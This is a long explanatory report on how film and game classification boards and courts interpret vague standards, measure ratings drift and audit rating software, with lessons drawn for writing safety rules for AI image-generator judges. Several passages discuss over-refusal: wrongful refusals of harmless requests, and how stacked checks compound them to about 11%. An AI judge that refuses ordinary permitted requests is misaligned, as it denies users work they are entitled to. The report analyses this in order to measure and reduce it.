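Under the Video Recordings Act, the BBFC must give "special regard" to the harm that a video's treatment of sex, violence and similar subjects could do, either to the people likely to watch it or to society if it affects how they behave. The Act's wording is harm that "may be caused". Parliament didn't specify how much harm matters or how probable it must be, and two disputes depended on those unanswered questions.

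The first case concerned R18, a category for explicit videos that only licensed sex shops may sell. In 1999 the BBFC refused to classify a group of videos unless the distributors removed all shots of penetration and some other material. The distributors appealed, and the Video Appeals Committee ruled four to one that the videos could be rated R18 uncut. The BBFC then challenged the decision in court.

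Both sides agreed that some children would see the videos and that some might be harmed, but nobody knew how many or how badly. The BBFC argued that it should refuse a video until someone had measured the risk and shown it to be acceptable. David Pannick, a barrister for one of the distributors, pointed out that, oddly, the BBFC could then pass a video whose known harm was outweighed by other factors but would have to refuse one whose harm was speculative.

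In *R v Video Appeals Committee of British Board of Film Classification* (2000), the England and Wales High Court ruled against the BBFC. Mr Justice Hooper held that "special regard" required a balancing exercise, in which the committee could give less weight to weak evidence of harm. He thought the BBFC's more cautious approach might also be reasonable, but it wasn't the only reasonable one. He found some inconsistencies in the committee's reasoning, but not enough to overturn its decision.

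So the BBFC and the committee could read the same words, accept much the same facts and lawfully reach opposite results. They had no instruction for what to do when evidence is lacking. A developer can supply one for a particular risk, such as "if you cannot tell whether a person in a sexual image is an adult, refuse". This would block some legitimate pictures of young-looking adults, but checkers who were unsure about someone's age would make the same decision.

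The second dispute was over *Manhunt 2*, a game in which the player escapes from a mental facility and kills his pursuers, often by creeping up on them with everyday objects. According to its case study *Manhunt 2*, the BBFC rejected the game in June 2007 for its bleak tone and "casual sadism", then rejected a revised version in October. The developer, Rockstar, appealed the second rejection and won by four votes to three.

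The BBFC went back to court, and this time it won. According to a summary of *R (on the application of British Board of Film Classification) v Video* by the barristers' chambers 5RB, Mr Justice Mitting found that the committee had wrongly looked only for actual harm, when "may be caused" also covered potential harm. The game wasn't yet on sale in Britain, so the committee had to judge the effects it might have there.

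The committee had also misused a remark by a Home Office minister, who had told Parliament that some works might have a "devastating" effect and that the BBFC should be able to refuse them. The committee treated the minister's example as the test. In the earlier R18 case, the BBFC's barrister had accused the committee of the same error, but Hooper disagreed.

Examples for an AI judge carry a similar risk. If a developer illustrates "graphic injury" only with a severed head, the judge may accept anything milder. Labelling each example "just over the line" or "far over the line" would reduce this problem.

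In March 2008 the committee reconsidered *Manhunt 2* under the corrected test and again voted four to three for Rockstar. The BBFC gave the game an 18. It told TechRadar that the judge had also required harm to be real and not "fanciful", and that it was "completely happy" with this definition, though it had lost the case. The repeated vote suggests that the members disagreed mainly about the game and its likely effects, not about the meaning of "harm", though the tally doesn't show why each member voted that way. The clearer definition was still useful to have for later cases.

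### Whether a survey can identify a "reasonable adult"

In Australia, the company AdultShop.com tried to use survey evidence to settle what a classification standard meant. It wanted an R 18+ for *Viva Erotica*, a 98-minute film made up of six explicit sex scenes with no plot or violence. The Classification Board had rated it X 18+, which meant shops could sell it only in the Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory. X 18+ covers real sex between consenting adults shown in a way "likely to cause offence to a reasonable adult". The R 18+ guidelines had a simpler general rule: "simulation, yes – the real thing, no".

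AdultShop argued that the film couldn't be offensive in this sense if most Australians weren't offended by such films. It submitted evidence from three academics. One, Katherine Albury, cited research since 1992 in which 56% to 75% of respondents thought adults should be able to get non-violent explicit material.

The Review Board considered the evidence and unanimously kept the X 18+ rating. It noted that the survey participants hadn't seen *Viva Erotica* or any similar film. The survey's question about availability was also a poor substitute for one about offence, since people can find something offensive and still think other adults should be free to buy it.

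In *Adultshop.Com Ltd v Members of the Classification Review Board* (2007), the Federal Court of Australia upheld the Board's decision and rejected the majority test. Justice Jacobson held that Board members had to make a value judgment that took account of Australia's diversity, from inner suburbs of Melbourne and Sydney to remote towns. He also read "likely" as requiring only a real chance of offence, not a probability above 50%.

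On this reading, even a good survey might not have helped AdultShop. Albury had acknowledged that the minority's views weren't unreasonable. If a quarter of adults are reasonably offended by a film, there is a real chance that it will offend a reasonable adult, even though most people don't mind it. The judge didn't make this calculation, but it shows how much the legal test differs from a majority vote.

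AdultShop appealed and lost again in *Adultshop.com Limited v Members of the Classification Review Board* (2008). Three judges of the Federal Court held that the Review Board could rely on its members' own perception of community standards together with any relevant evidence, and doubted that the members needed formal evidence on this. They also allowed the Review Board to treat "simulation, yes – the real thing, no" as broadly representative of those standards, because elected ministers had adopted the rule after public consultation.

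This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the Review Board treated the ministers' rule as evidence of what the public thought and used it to help discount surveys that had asked the public directly. The court had a sensible reason to accept this, since Parliament had given the decision to the Review Board and not to pollsters. But as a result, the phrase "reasonable adult" mostly determines who decides, and researchers would struggle to prove any particular decision wrong.

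A developer should therefore be wary of asking an AI judge whether an image "would offend a reasonable person". The American test, which asks what most parents would think, is easier to check. To make a rule testable, a developer could name the population, show people in it the kind of image in question, ask whether it offends them, and state what percentage counts as enough. The developer would still have to decide how much protection to give the minority.

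### "Promotes or supports" in New Zealand

New Zealand automatically bans a publication if it "promotes or supports" one of the listed activities, or "tends to" do so. The leading case, *Moonen v Film and Literature Board of Review*, reached the Court of Appeal in 1999. The lawreports.nz headnote (2000) identifies the main issue as the relationship between censorship law and the right to free expression.

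The censor W. K. Hastings writes in *Relatively free speech* that the Court told censors to "use a light hand" when deciding whether a publication promotes something on the list. They had to consider freedom of expression fully, and any restriction had to be demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society. When the case returned to the Court in 2002, the judges considered whether "descriptive material" tended to promote or support an activity, according to lawreports.nz, *Moonen v Film and Literature Board of Review* (2002).

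Hastings counted seven hearings before the Board of Review, the High Court and the Court of Appeal, and wrote that the classifications "barely changed". As with *Manhunt 2*, judges changed how a panel had to reason but had little effect on the result.

The dispute over description is useful for anyone drafting a rule against images that "promote" violence or self-harm. A picture can show an act in detail without recommending it, or glamorise it while showing very little. The drafter needs to decide whether promotion depends on the user's purpose or the picture's likely effect, then list visible signs of approval, such as a slogan or a triumphant pose. Otherwise, a checker may treat every vivid depiction as promotion.

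A second New Zealand dispute depended on how to interpret the words "such as". Two American videos argued against equal rights for gay people, and one of them presented homosexuality as a cause of the spread of AIDS. In 1994 the labelling body rated them suitable for people aged 16 and over. A campaign group, the Human Rights Action Group, got permission to submit them to the Classification Office, which restricted them to adults in 1996. The group then asked the Board of Review to ban them completely, and the Board did so in 1997. In *Living Word Distributors v. Human Rights Action Group* (2000), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand noted that possessing a banned video was an offence even for someone who had no reason to know of the ban.

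The censorship law covered publications that dealt with "matters such as sex, horror, crime, cruelty, or violence". The High Court read this list as examples, to which a censor could add sexual orientation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and allowed the distributor's appeal. It held that the list immediately limited the law's reach, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database.

Drafters of safety specifications often use "such as" too. An AI judge applying the rule "do not produce images of weapons such as guns and knives" has to guess whether a baseball bat counts. A closed list would produce more agreement but miss some weapons. If the list stays open, the rule needs a sentence explaining what the examples have in common.

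### How likely is "likely"?

These disputes involved four different expressions of probability, and lawmakers or judges had to explain each one:

| Place and year of ruling | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Dallas, 1968** | "Likely" to encourage delinquency | A substantial probability of giving young people a certain impression |
| **Australia, 2007** | "Likely" to cause offence | A real chance, which can be below 50% |
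| **Britain, 2008** | Harm that "may be" caused | Potential harm, as long as it is real and not fanciful |
| **New Zealand, 2005** | "Tends to" | Likely, in the sense of a real, material or substantial risk |

The New Zealand meaning comes from a dispute over the Japanese film *Visitor Q*, which lawreports.nz summarises in *Society for the Promotion of Community Standards Inc v Film and Literature* (2005). Australian judges explained "likely" as a "real chance", while New Zealand judges explained "tends to" as "likely" and then had to explain "likely" as well. Many readers would take "likely" to mean "more likely than not", and an AI judge trained on ordinary writing might too.

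Replacing the word with a number wouldn't help much. Neither a board member nor an AI judge can tell from a picture whether it has a 20% or a 40% chance of harming someone. A drafter who has evidence about harm can use it to choose which images to forbid, then describe those images by their visible features so that the checker doesn't have to estimate a probability for each picture.

### How far earlier decisions bind

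A court's interpretation of the law binds the panel below it. After the 2008 judgment, the British committee had to apply the High Court's reading of "may be caused". An earlier rating has much less authority. New Zealand's Board of Review must disregard the Classification Office's decision on the work it is reviewing. In Australia, it is a legal error to apply even a valid policy without considering the merits of the case. The BBFC's director, Robin Duval, said in the R18 case that the BBFC considered each video on its own merits and that its guidelines were "guidelines only".

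Boards still compare titles. The BBFC passed the first *Manhunt* uncut at 18 in 2003. When it rejected the sequel, it said that the first game was already at the very top of the category and that the second focused more unrelentingly on killing. The Australian Review Board contrasted *Viva Erotica*, for which AdultShop had claimed no merit, with examples of films with real sex that it had treated as exceptions because of their artistic or other merit.

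The comparison with *Manhunt* is a good model for using precedent. The BBFC picked the closest earlier case, said how near it was to the limit, and identified what was different. A developer's library of example images would be more useful with the same three pieces of information. Without them, an AI judge could match a new image to a similar permitted one but couldn't determine whether the new image was slightly milder or slightly worse, or how close the permitted one was to the limit.

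The history of the R18 category shows precedent going wrong. According to Duval, the BBFC applied a consistent policy from 1983 until early 1997. It then relaxed the standard on a trial basis because a Home Office minister had advised that strict rules were feeding a black market. By November 1997 it had restored the old standard after the police, customs officers and the Home Office raised concerns. The BBFC wrote new guidelines the next year and presented them at nine public meetings attended by 742 people.

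Meanwhile, a distributor appealed over the video *Makin' Whoopee!*. The committee considered only whether it was legally obscene, decided it wasn't, and gave it an R18. The BBFC then passed a small number of similarly explicit videos, in breach of the guidelines it had just published. Duval stopped this when he arrived in January 1999. He thought the BBFC had been wrong to rely on obscenity alone, because the law also required it to consider harm.

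An explicit video might have passed in mid-1997, failed that winter, passed in late 1998 and failed again in early 1999, all under the same category name. The appeal ruling added to the confusion because the BBFC applied it to a question the committee hadn't considered. A developer can avoid this by recording which version of the rule was in force and which question each example settled, since an image that passed a check for nudity may never have been checked for violence.

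### Why a low appeal rate is weak evidence of consistency

Australia's Review Board decides three to four cases a year. If 2024–25 was a typical year for the Classification Board, that is about one review for every 240 of its decisions. This low rate does not by itself show that nearly everyone accepts the other ratings as correct.

Cost is one reason not to appeal. According to the annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board, Australian review fees cover only part of the cost of a review, but an applicant may also pay for lawyers and experts. Senior barristers represented both sides in the R18 case. A distributor with a small film could easily decide that a better rating wasn't worth the money or the delay.

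Who may appeal matters at least as much. In Britain, a parent who thinks the BBFC has been too lenient can't take the case to the Video Appeals Committee, and the distributor has no reason to, so the appeal rate is almost no guide to how often ratings are too low. New Zealand lets outside groups challenge ratings. If only the distributor could have challenged the original rating of the videos about gay rights, the disagreement between the three bodies might never have become known.

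Distributors can also change the work. The BBFC offered to classify the R18 videos if the distributors cut them, and Rockstar revised *Manhunt 2* before it appealed. The original version remains banned in Britain. If the BBFC had accepted the revised version in October 2007, Rockstar would not have needed to appeal, and the appeal statistics would not have included this serious dispute.

A board can make many mistakes that never show up in its appeal figures. Suppose it rates 1,000 films and gets 100 wrong, half of them too strictly and half too leniently. Nobody appeals the 50 lenient ratings. In 45 of the strict cases, distributors accept the rating or cut the film. They appeal the other five and win three. Only 0.5% of the board's ratings are appealed and 0.3% are reversed, but 10% are wrong. A board that made only five mistakes could have the same appeal record.

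The share of appeals that succeed can mislead in the other direction. The British committee sided with the distributor over *Makin' Whoopee!*, the later R18 videos and *Manhunt 2*, but these were unusually difficult cases near the limit of what the BBFC would allow. New Zealand's court cases are also concentrated in a few disputes. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Film and Literature Board of Review Relevant Court Decisions* lists 19 documents from 1997 to 2005, but they come from only eight disputes. Five of the documents concern the French film *Baise-moi*, and four concern *Moonen*.

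Complaints about an image generator, like British appeals, are mostly about decisions that seem too strict. Users complain when the system refuses a harmless request, but someone who asked for a gory picture and got it has no reason to object. A developer would learn more by having people independently re-rate a random sample of both refused requests and allowed images.

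## What content analyses show about drift and uneven treatment

Researchers can use content analysis to check a board's ratings. They record how much violence, sex or swearing each film in a sample contains, then compare the results with the ratings. Unlike appeals, this method covers films that nobody complained about, including ones that the board may have rated too leniently. Much of this research concerns American films, and its best-known finding is that PG-13 films have become more violent.

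### How PG-13 films changed

In 2004 Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota published a study of 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003. They took the films' ratings from the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) and descriptions of their content from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, two independent services (Harvard Gazette, 2004).

Thompson and Yokota found ratings drift, which they called "ratings creep". Esensten reported in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent* that violence and sex had increased in PG films, sex and profanity in R films, and all three in PG-13 films. Thompson and Yokota concluded that a PG-13 film at the time of their study might have been rated R in 1992. One of their examples of drift was *The Santa Clause*, a 1994 PG comedy with less violence and sex than its G-rated 2002 sequel.

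A film critic objected to that example in Decent Films' *Ratings Creep?*. The first film shows a family breaking up, which could easily upset a child more than the remarriage in the sequel. A score for violence, sex and profanity would not reflect that difference.

A bigger problem is that reviewers at the two services may have become more thorough over those 12 years, which would have raised their scores even if the films had stayed the same.

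Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer's *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* (2010) used 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, coded for how explicit their violence and sex were. The sample was half of the 30 highest-earning films of each year, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Under MPAA's Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (2010). "Violence" meant intentionally inflicting pain or harm on a character, or evidence of an intention to harm.

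Researchers found that film ratings had drifted for violence but not for sex. PG-13 films from 2001 to 2006 were significantly more violent than R-rated films from 1977 to 1984. As an example, the Center compared *Mission: Impossible 2*, a PG-13 film from 2000, with two older R-rated films, *Magnum Force* and *48 Hours*.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a film can get an R for language or sex alone. *48 Hours*, for example, has so much swearing that it would probably have received an R even without its violence. The average violence in old R-rated films is therefore lower than the level needed to earn an R for violence.

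### Counting gunshots

The most careful of these studies, *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013), counted shootings in 945 films from 1950 to 2012. It sampled the top 30 films in the same way as Nalkur and her colleagues, and two of its researchers had worked on their study, so most of the films are probably the same. The two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

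Coders first marked violent sequences in each film. Five coders then checked the violent five-minute segments of films released since 1985 for guns. They had trained on 27 other films. The researchers didn't tell them the year or rating of the films they coded, which reduces the risk that their expectations affected the results, although they could still tell older films from recent ones by watching them.

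The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two coders. Alpha was 0.80 for violent sequences and 0.91 for gun violence. Coders probably agreed more on gun violence partly because of how it was defined. They only had to decide whether someone fired a handheld gun and hit a living target, whereas for a violent sequence they had to judge whether a character intended to cause injury.

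The coders found 783 segments with gun violence. Between 1985 and 2012, the rate of gun violence fell slightly in G and PG films and showed no trend in R-rated films. It rose steeply in PG-13 films, where it matched or exceeded the R level from 2009 and was above the R average in 2012.

The long trend is more reliable than any single year because the sample had 166 PG-13 films over 28 years, or about six a year, and a couple of war films could change a year's average. The size of the increase is uncertain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) put it at more than threefold since 1985, while a follow-up article, *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, described the same increase as more than twofold. Bushman and colleagues reported a starting rate of zero, which makes a multiple impossible to calculate.

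The follow-up added films from 2013 to 2015. Its lead author, Dan Romer, said the trend "continues unabated", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films*. Those counts are more than ten years old, so they are a poor guide to current films.

However, an analysis of the 100 top-grossing films of each year from 1996 to 2004 found no significant increase in violence, sex, smoking, drinking or drug use within any rating category. It covered a shorter period and measured violence only by its general frequency, so it could have missed scenes becoming more explicit. But it suggests that whether researchers find drift depends partly on the years and the measure they choose.

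### A rising average and a fixed threshold

Even a real increase in PG-13 violence doesn't prove that the raters became more lenient. Suppose a board gives an R to every film that scores above 10 for violence and never changes this threshold. In 1985 the typical PG-13 film scores 4. Studios then notice that teenagers can see PG-13 films without an adult and start making more violent action films, until the typical PG-13 film scores 9. The typical score has more than doubled, but the board would still rate every film as it would have in 1985.

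Samples of hit films are especially prone to this problem. MPR News' *Study* (2013) pointed out that an analysis of the most popular films reflects audience taste as much as Hollywood's output. Films can also become milder without any decision by a board. The film researcher Stephen Follows reported in *Which countries care most about sex in movies?* that sexual content had fallen by 40% since 2000.

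The comparison with R-rated films has a related weakness, because many R-rated hits aren't about violence. *Themes Depicted in Top-grossing Rated-R Films Released from 2012 to 2017* covered 25 films, nine of which were dramas or comedies without an action label. If the R category includes enough such films, PG-13 films can average more shootings even though every extremely violent film gets an R.

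To find out whether the threshold moved, researchers would have to give current raters old borderline films mixed in with new ones. The BBFC does something similar whenever a distributor resubmits an old film, as with *Raging Bull*. But distributors choose which films to resubmit, so those films aren't a fair sample.

Developers of image generators can do this test far more easily by putting a fixed set of, say, 100 borderline images through every new version of the AI judge. If the judge refuses 40 of them in March and 25 in June, the drop can't be due to users asking for different things, whereas a drop in the overall refusal rate could be.

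### Sex and violence

Nalkur and her colleagues found that the American system separated films by sexual content better than by violence. Only R-rated films had become more sexually explicit than films from before the ratings began. In a statement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Romer, one of the researchers, argued from the gun study that raters should give films an R for extreme gun violence, as they already do for sex.

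Thompson and Yokota, however, had found more sex in PG and PG-13 films as well. They used a much larger sample that wasn't limited to the biggest hits, and they measured content differently, so both results could be correct. The evidence for drift is still stronger for violence, where both studies found it.

The wording of the rules may explain some of the difference. The Motion Picture Association's rules set a threshold for nudity but none for violence. Raters have less room to reinterpret "more than brief nudity" over 20 years than "extreme" violence.

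Comparing cut and uncut versions of a film gives a closer look at where raters draw the line on sex, because the cuts show which shots mattered. The actress Jennifer Tilly recalled that, in a sex scene between the two leads of the Wachowskis' 1996 thriller *Bound*, the raters found the implied movement of a hand too convincing. The directors substituted takes that hid the hand but showed a breast. They considered these takes "10 times more graphic", according to SlashFilm's *R-Rated Movie Scenes We Never Got To See In The Original Cut*, but the raters accepted the new version.

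If Tilly remembered this correctly, the raters cared more about the apparent sex act than about the amount of bare skin. That is a defensible standard, but a researcher who counted nudity would score the accepted version as stronger.

The BBFC passed the 2001 drama *Monster's Ball* uncut at 15. It explained that one sex scene might have justified an 18 in a film that offered "sexual thrills as the primary pleasure". Wayne Kramer, the director of *The Cooler*, complained in *In My Opinion* that his film got an NC-17 in the United States for sexual content but was rated for ages 15 and over in most other countries. Kramer was defending his own film, and his account was slightly imprecise, since neither France nor Germany has a 15 category.

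People remember these films because of the disputes, so they can't show how often American raters are stricter on sex than on violence. A board can be stricter on sex and still be consistent. For example, it could give every explicit sex scene an R and every bloodless gunfight a PG-13, though Swedish viewers might find those priorities strange.

Some content hardly affected the ratings. Thompson and Yokota found smoking in 79% of the films they studied, at a time when smoking wasn't one of the MPAA's criteria. They found alcohol, tobacco or drugs in 93% of the films and in 51% of those rated G. A parent who assumed that a G rating meant no drinking or smoking would often have been wrong, even though the raters had followed their rules.

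### One set of films, many boards

In 2014, Price, Palsson and Gentile compared how boards in different countries rated the same films, using a sample of more than 1,000. They used content scores from Screen It! or Kids in Mind to estimate how much weight each country gives to sex, violence and profanity when deciding whether a film needs a mature rating.

Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. Across all the countries, the United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex, while Scandinavian countries gave the least weight to sex and the most to violence. The researchers found the American approach puzzling because they considered the evidence of harm to children strongest for violence.

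Follows made a larger and more recent comparison of 5,918 films released from 2000 to 2023, with ratings from 44 countries. He numbered the steps on each country's scale and calculated the correlation between a film's rating and his measures of its violence and sex. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rise exactly in line with the content, and 0 that the two have no linear relationship. These are his results for six of the countries:

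| Country | Correlation with violence | Correlation with sex |
|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| **Sweden** | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| **Denmark** | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| **Canada** | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| **United Kingdom** | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| **Singapore** | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The Scandinavian pattern matches the earlier study closely, but the American one matches less well. Follows found a 0.44 correlation with sex for the United States, the same as for Britain and lower than for Canada or Ireland. The two studies covered different films and used different statistics, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason for caution about the idea that American raters are uniquely strict about sex.

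Follows interprets a low correlation as a sign of a lenient board, but correlation doesn't measure strictness. If Singapore moved every film up one step, its ratings would be stricter but the correlation would stay the same. He also built his content measures partly from information published by the BBFC and the MPAA, which could raise the correlations for Britain and the United States.

The main difficulty in judging consistency is that a low correlation has two possible causes. A board may give violence little weight and rate films mostly on sex or language, or it may give violence a lot of weight but apply its criteria erratically. Either could produce a figure like Singapore's 0.37. Erratic application is a fault, but giving violence little weight is a difference in values that rater training should not remove.

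A researcher could distinguish inconsistency from a difference in values by comparing pairs of films that are alike in every element the board considers. If the board often gives such films different ratings, it is applying its criteria inconsistently. If it rates them alike, its disagreement with Norway is about values. A company that offers its image generator in several countries needs to make the same distinction. It might reasonably use different limits for nudity in Sweden and Singapore, but two users in Sweden should get the same answer to the same request.

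### "Has the society changed?"

Boards answer the charge of drift by saying that ratings are supposed to change. According to the MPAA's *G is for Golden* (2018), the American system was "designed to evolve with the times", and its raters are supposed to follow parents' opinions.

Jack Valenti, who created the ratings and still ran the MPAA in 2004, called Thompson and Yokota's study "deeply flawed" for treating every decade as the same. He asked whether Americans had "the same acceptability bar" as 15 years earlier. His example was *Midnight Cowboy*, which was rated X in 1969 but won the Academy Award for best picture.

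Valenti was right that a change in content isn't automatically an error. If most parents now accept something at PG-13 that their own parents would have rejected, raters who try to reflect parents' opinions ought to change the rating. But if Nalkur and her colleagues are right that only violence drifted, a general relaxation of attitudes can't explain it. American parents would have had to become more relaxed about violence but not about sex. That is possible, and the MPAA could have supported it with survey evidence.

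Another possible explanation is that raters may become desensitized by watching so many films. Valenti said that they would watch about 600 in a year, far more than almost any parent. *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 610 American parents. The more often parents had recently been to the cinema, the more justified they thought gun violence was and the more willing they were to let their child see it. Watching films may not have caused this, since people who dislike violence may stay at home. But if it did, raters could gradually become more lenient than the parents they are supposed to represent, without noticing.

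Even an intended change causes trouble if nobody announces it. Thompson pointed out that parents who judge PG-13 by the films of a decade ago are "in for some surprises". The BBFC deals with this by publishing new guidelines and saying what has changed, as it did when it became stricter on violence in 2024. An image generator's developer could likewise list the kinds of image that each new version of its safety specification treats differently. Anyone who later found an unlisted change would know it was unintended.

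### What a count leaves out

Bushman and colleagues counted guns that fire energy beams the same way as guns that fire bullets, but American raters distinguish between them. In its guide for parents, CARA lists laser guns among the unrealistic weapons that may appear in a PG film, and adds that real guns should be infrequent at that level, generally with no visible bullet impacts. A space adventure full of laser fire could therefore have a very high count and still deserve its PG.

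The researchers also ignored blood in their count and didn't separate self-defence from attack. The follow-up article acknowledged that PG-13 films increasingly leave out blood and suffering, and that comic-book characters are more often involved in the shooting. It quoted the director of the ratings board calling such violence "less realistic" and "neither graphic nor brutal". So the raters could have applied their criteria correctly to every film in the sample and still produced the trend the researchers found.

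The researchers object mainly to the criteria. They worry that bloodless shootings make guns look exciting and hide what guns do. If they are right, a rule that rewards a director for removing the blood may be counterproductive. Training raters to agree with one another wouldn't answer this serious objection. It also applies to image generators, since a rule against "graphic" violence would refuse a photorealistic picture of a gunshot wound and allow a glamorous picture of the gunman.

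Parents also consider whether violence is justified. In the 2018 experiment, Romer and colleagues showed each parent four 90-second film clips of either justified or relatively unjustified gun violence, with the blood and suffering edited out. They estimated that a fairly permissive parent would consider the justified violence suitable from age 15 and the unjustified violence from just under 16. Both ages are well above 13, which supports the complaint that PG-13 is too broad.

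Researchers can choose to code context. Nugent (1987), in *Sex, violence and 'family' entertainment*, an analysis of popular videos for the Australian Institute of Criminology, recorded the severity, context and consequences of aggression as well as its frequency. Coding more features takes longer, and coders will probably agree less about whether violence is justified than about whether someone fired a gun. The MPAA would presumably still have reservations. Its *Rating Films Based on Their Content* (2014), written after complaints about the ratings of *Love Is Strange* and *Pride*, described comparing films as often "comparing apples to oranges".

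Single images are much easier to compare than two-hour films. A developer can make two pictures of the same wounded soldier that differ only in the amount of blood, or only in whether the style is photographic or cartoonish. If realism matters under the safety specification, the AI judge may give different answers for the photograph and the cartoon. But if its answers differ when only the colour of the soldier's uniform changes, it is treating like cases differently. The developer can detect this inconsistency without first defining "graphic".

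## Questionnaires and rating software checked against the boards

Researchers count shootings and swear words to study existing ratings, and some countries use similar records to produce ratings. A person or a program notes what a film or game contains, and fixed rules turn the notes into an age category. Boards then rate some of the same titles themselves and compare the results. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether outsiders can apply a board's criteria the way the board does. They are also easy to misread, because a single audit of 66 titles can support a success rate anywhere from 20% to 94%.

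### How a questionnaire produces a rating

Kijkwijzer, the Dutch rating system, calculates a film's rating from a questionnaire. The Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media (NICAM) runs the system, and trained coders answer factual questions about what the film shows. Their answers about each element, such as violence or sex, yield an age, and the highest of these ages becomes the film's rating.

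If a coder's answers about an adventure film yield age ratings of 12 for violence, 9 for frightening scenes and 6 for sex, the film gets a 12. Whoever wrote the questionnaire decided in advance which answers lead to which age, so the coder never has to decide whether the film feels like a 12.

Two coders can still disagree about an answer. If a second coder's answers yield 6 for frightening scenes, the film is still rated 12 and nobody notices the disagreement. But if they answer one question about an injury differently, the violence rating might rise from 12 to 16, and the film's overall rating with it. Testers should therefore compare the coders' answers as well as their ratings. The answers also show which question needs rewriting. By contrast, when two Australian panels disagree about whether themes are "strong", nobody can tell which part of the guidelines caused the disagreement.

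When a film's rating is the highest grade given to any of its elements, even an unbiased coder will tend to err on the strict side. Suppose a film's violence and themes both belong in the Australian M category, and everything else is much milder. For each of those two elements, the coder independently has a 10% chance of grading one step too high and a 10% chance of grading one step too low. The film's rating is too high if either grade is too high, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). It is too low only if both grades are too low, which happens 1% of the time (0.1²).

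An image generator has the same problem if it runs several checks and any one of them can refuse a request. If six checks each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, the generator refuses about 11% of them.

### One set of answers for many countries

The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) uses a questionnaire to rate mobile and online games. The developer answers questions about the game's content and how strong that content is, and the software calculates a rating and content advice for each participating country. Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) lists rating bodies covering the United States and Canada, Brazil, Germany, Europe and South Korea among those that had adopted the system.

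This design separates facts from values, which was hard to do when comparing film ratings across countries. Every country's rating is based on the same answers about a game, so if Germany and Brazil rate it differently, the reason must be their rules. An image generator's developer could likewise produce one description of each image and apply each country's limits to it.

Software can also apply a new rule to every new case from the day the rule takes effect. In September 2024, Australia set a minimum rating of M for games that sell random rewards, such as loot boxes, and R 18+ for games with simulated gambling. According to the annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board, the IARC software issued 7,501 R 18+ ratings in 2024–25, up from 1,944 the year before. M ratings rose by 32%, while PG and MA 15+ ratings each fell by more than a tenth. The new rules are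 probably the reason, since the ratings that grew most, R 18+ and M, are the ones they set as minimums.

The weak point of a questionnaire is that the developer fills it in. A developer knows the game better than any rater, but may want a low rating so that more people can buy it.

### Who else can rate films in Australia

Three companies rate films with approved software. Netflix and Amazon rate what they stream, and Spherex rates films for its clients. Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool* explains that officials help a company program its tool and test its accuracy before a minister approves it. The tool must produce ratings and content advice consistent with the Board's, adapt when the criteria change, and be able to refuse classification. Its decisions legally count as the Board's, but the Board can revoke any of them and substitute its own.

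When Netflix launched its rating system in Britain, people tagged content by hand and an algorithm turned the tags into a rating (BBFC, 2019). Netflix's Australian tool probably works in much the same way. If so, a person identifies and tags a stabbing, and the software only calculates how that tag affects the rating.

Australia also accredits people to rate films and games once they complete official training and pass an exam. The training uses examples to explain the Board's standards, so classifiers learn some of the precedent that the written guidelines leave out. They are not allowed to rate anything likely to be X 18+ or refused classification. Their decisions rose from 162 in 2023–24 to 2,958 in 2024–25, largely because Warner Bros. Discovery used accredited classifiers to prepare for the Australian launch of its streaming service HBO Max.

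Distributors can also reuse a rating that a television broadcaster has already given a programme. They did this 1,299 times in 2024–25, up from 21 the year before, again mostly for HBO Max. The Board cannot revoke these ratings. The Review Board could have reconsidered them but reviewed none that year.

Australia's national database labels each decision by who made it. According to Australian Classification's *Industry classifications*, a tool's decision appears as "External API". The label means little to a parent, but an auditor can use it to compare sources. The developer of an image generator could similarly compare its prompt check and image check by recording which one refused each request.

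### Tuning first, then testing

Netflix's tool went through a two-phase pilot before its final approval. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes the first phase, which ran from December 2016 to October 2017. Auditors examined 119 titles, some chosen at random and others for a specific reason, and told Netflix what the tool had got wrong. Netflix adjusted the tool repeatedly, and after each adjustment the auditors drew their next titles from those the latest version had rated.

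After that, they ran the real test on 127 random titles. The tool gave the same rating as the Board, or one step higher in a borderline case, 96% of the time. Keeping the two phases apart was good practice, because if Netflix had tuned the tool on those same 127 titles, a high score could have meant only that the tool had been fitted to those titles. Developers who keep rewording a rule until an AI judge gets their example images right have the same reason to hold some images back for testing.

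The pilot is less useful as a test of agreement between trained people. For each title, a trained official watched the film and recommended a rating. The Board then read the official's report, watched the film if it chose to, and made the decision. The headline results cover only the tool, not how often the Board overruled the official. That figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the Board knew the official's opinion before deciding.

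### The audit of Netflix's ratings from 2018

The tool made 2,027 decisions in 2018. Australian Classification picked 68 of them at random, dropped two titles that the Board had already rated before, and had the Board watch the other 66. Its list of results gives both ratings for every title, and they add up as follows:

| Tool's rating | Board: G | Board: PG | Board: M | Board: MA 15+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
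| **G** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **PG** | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| **MA 15+** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

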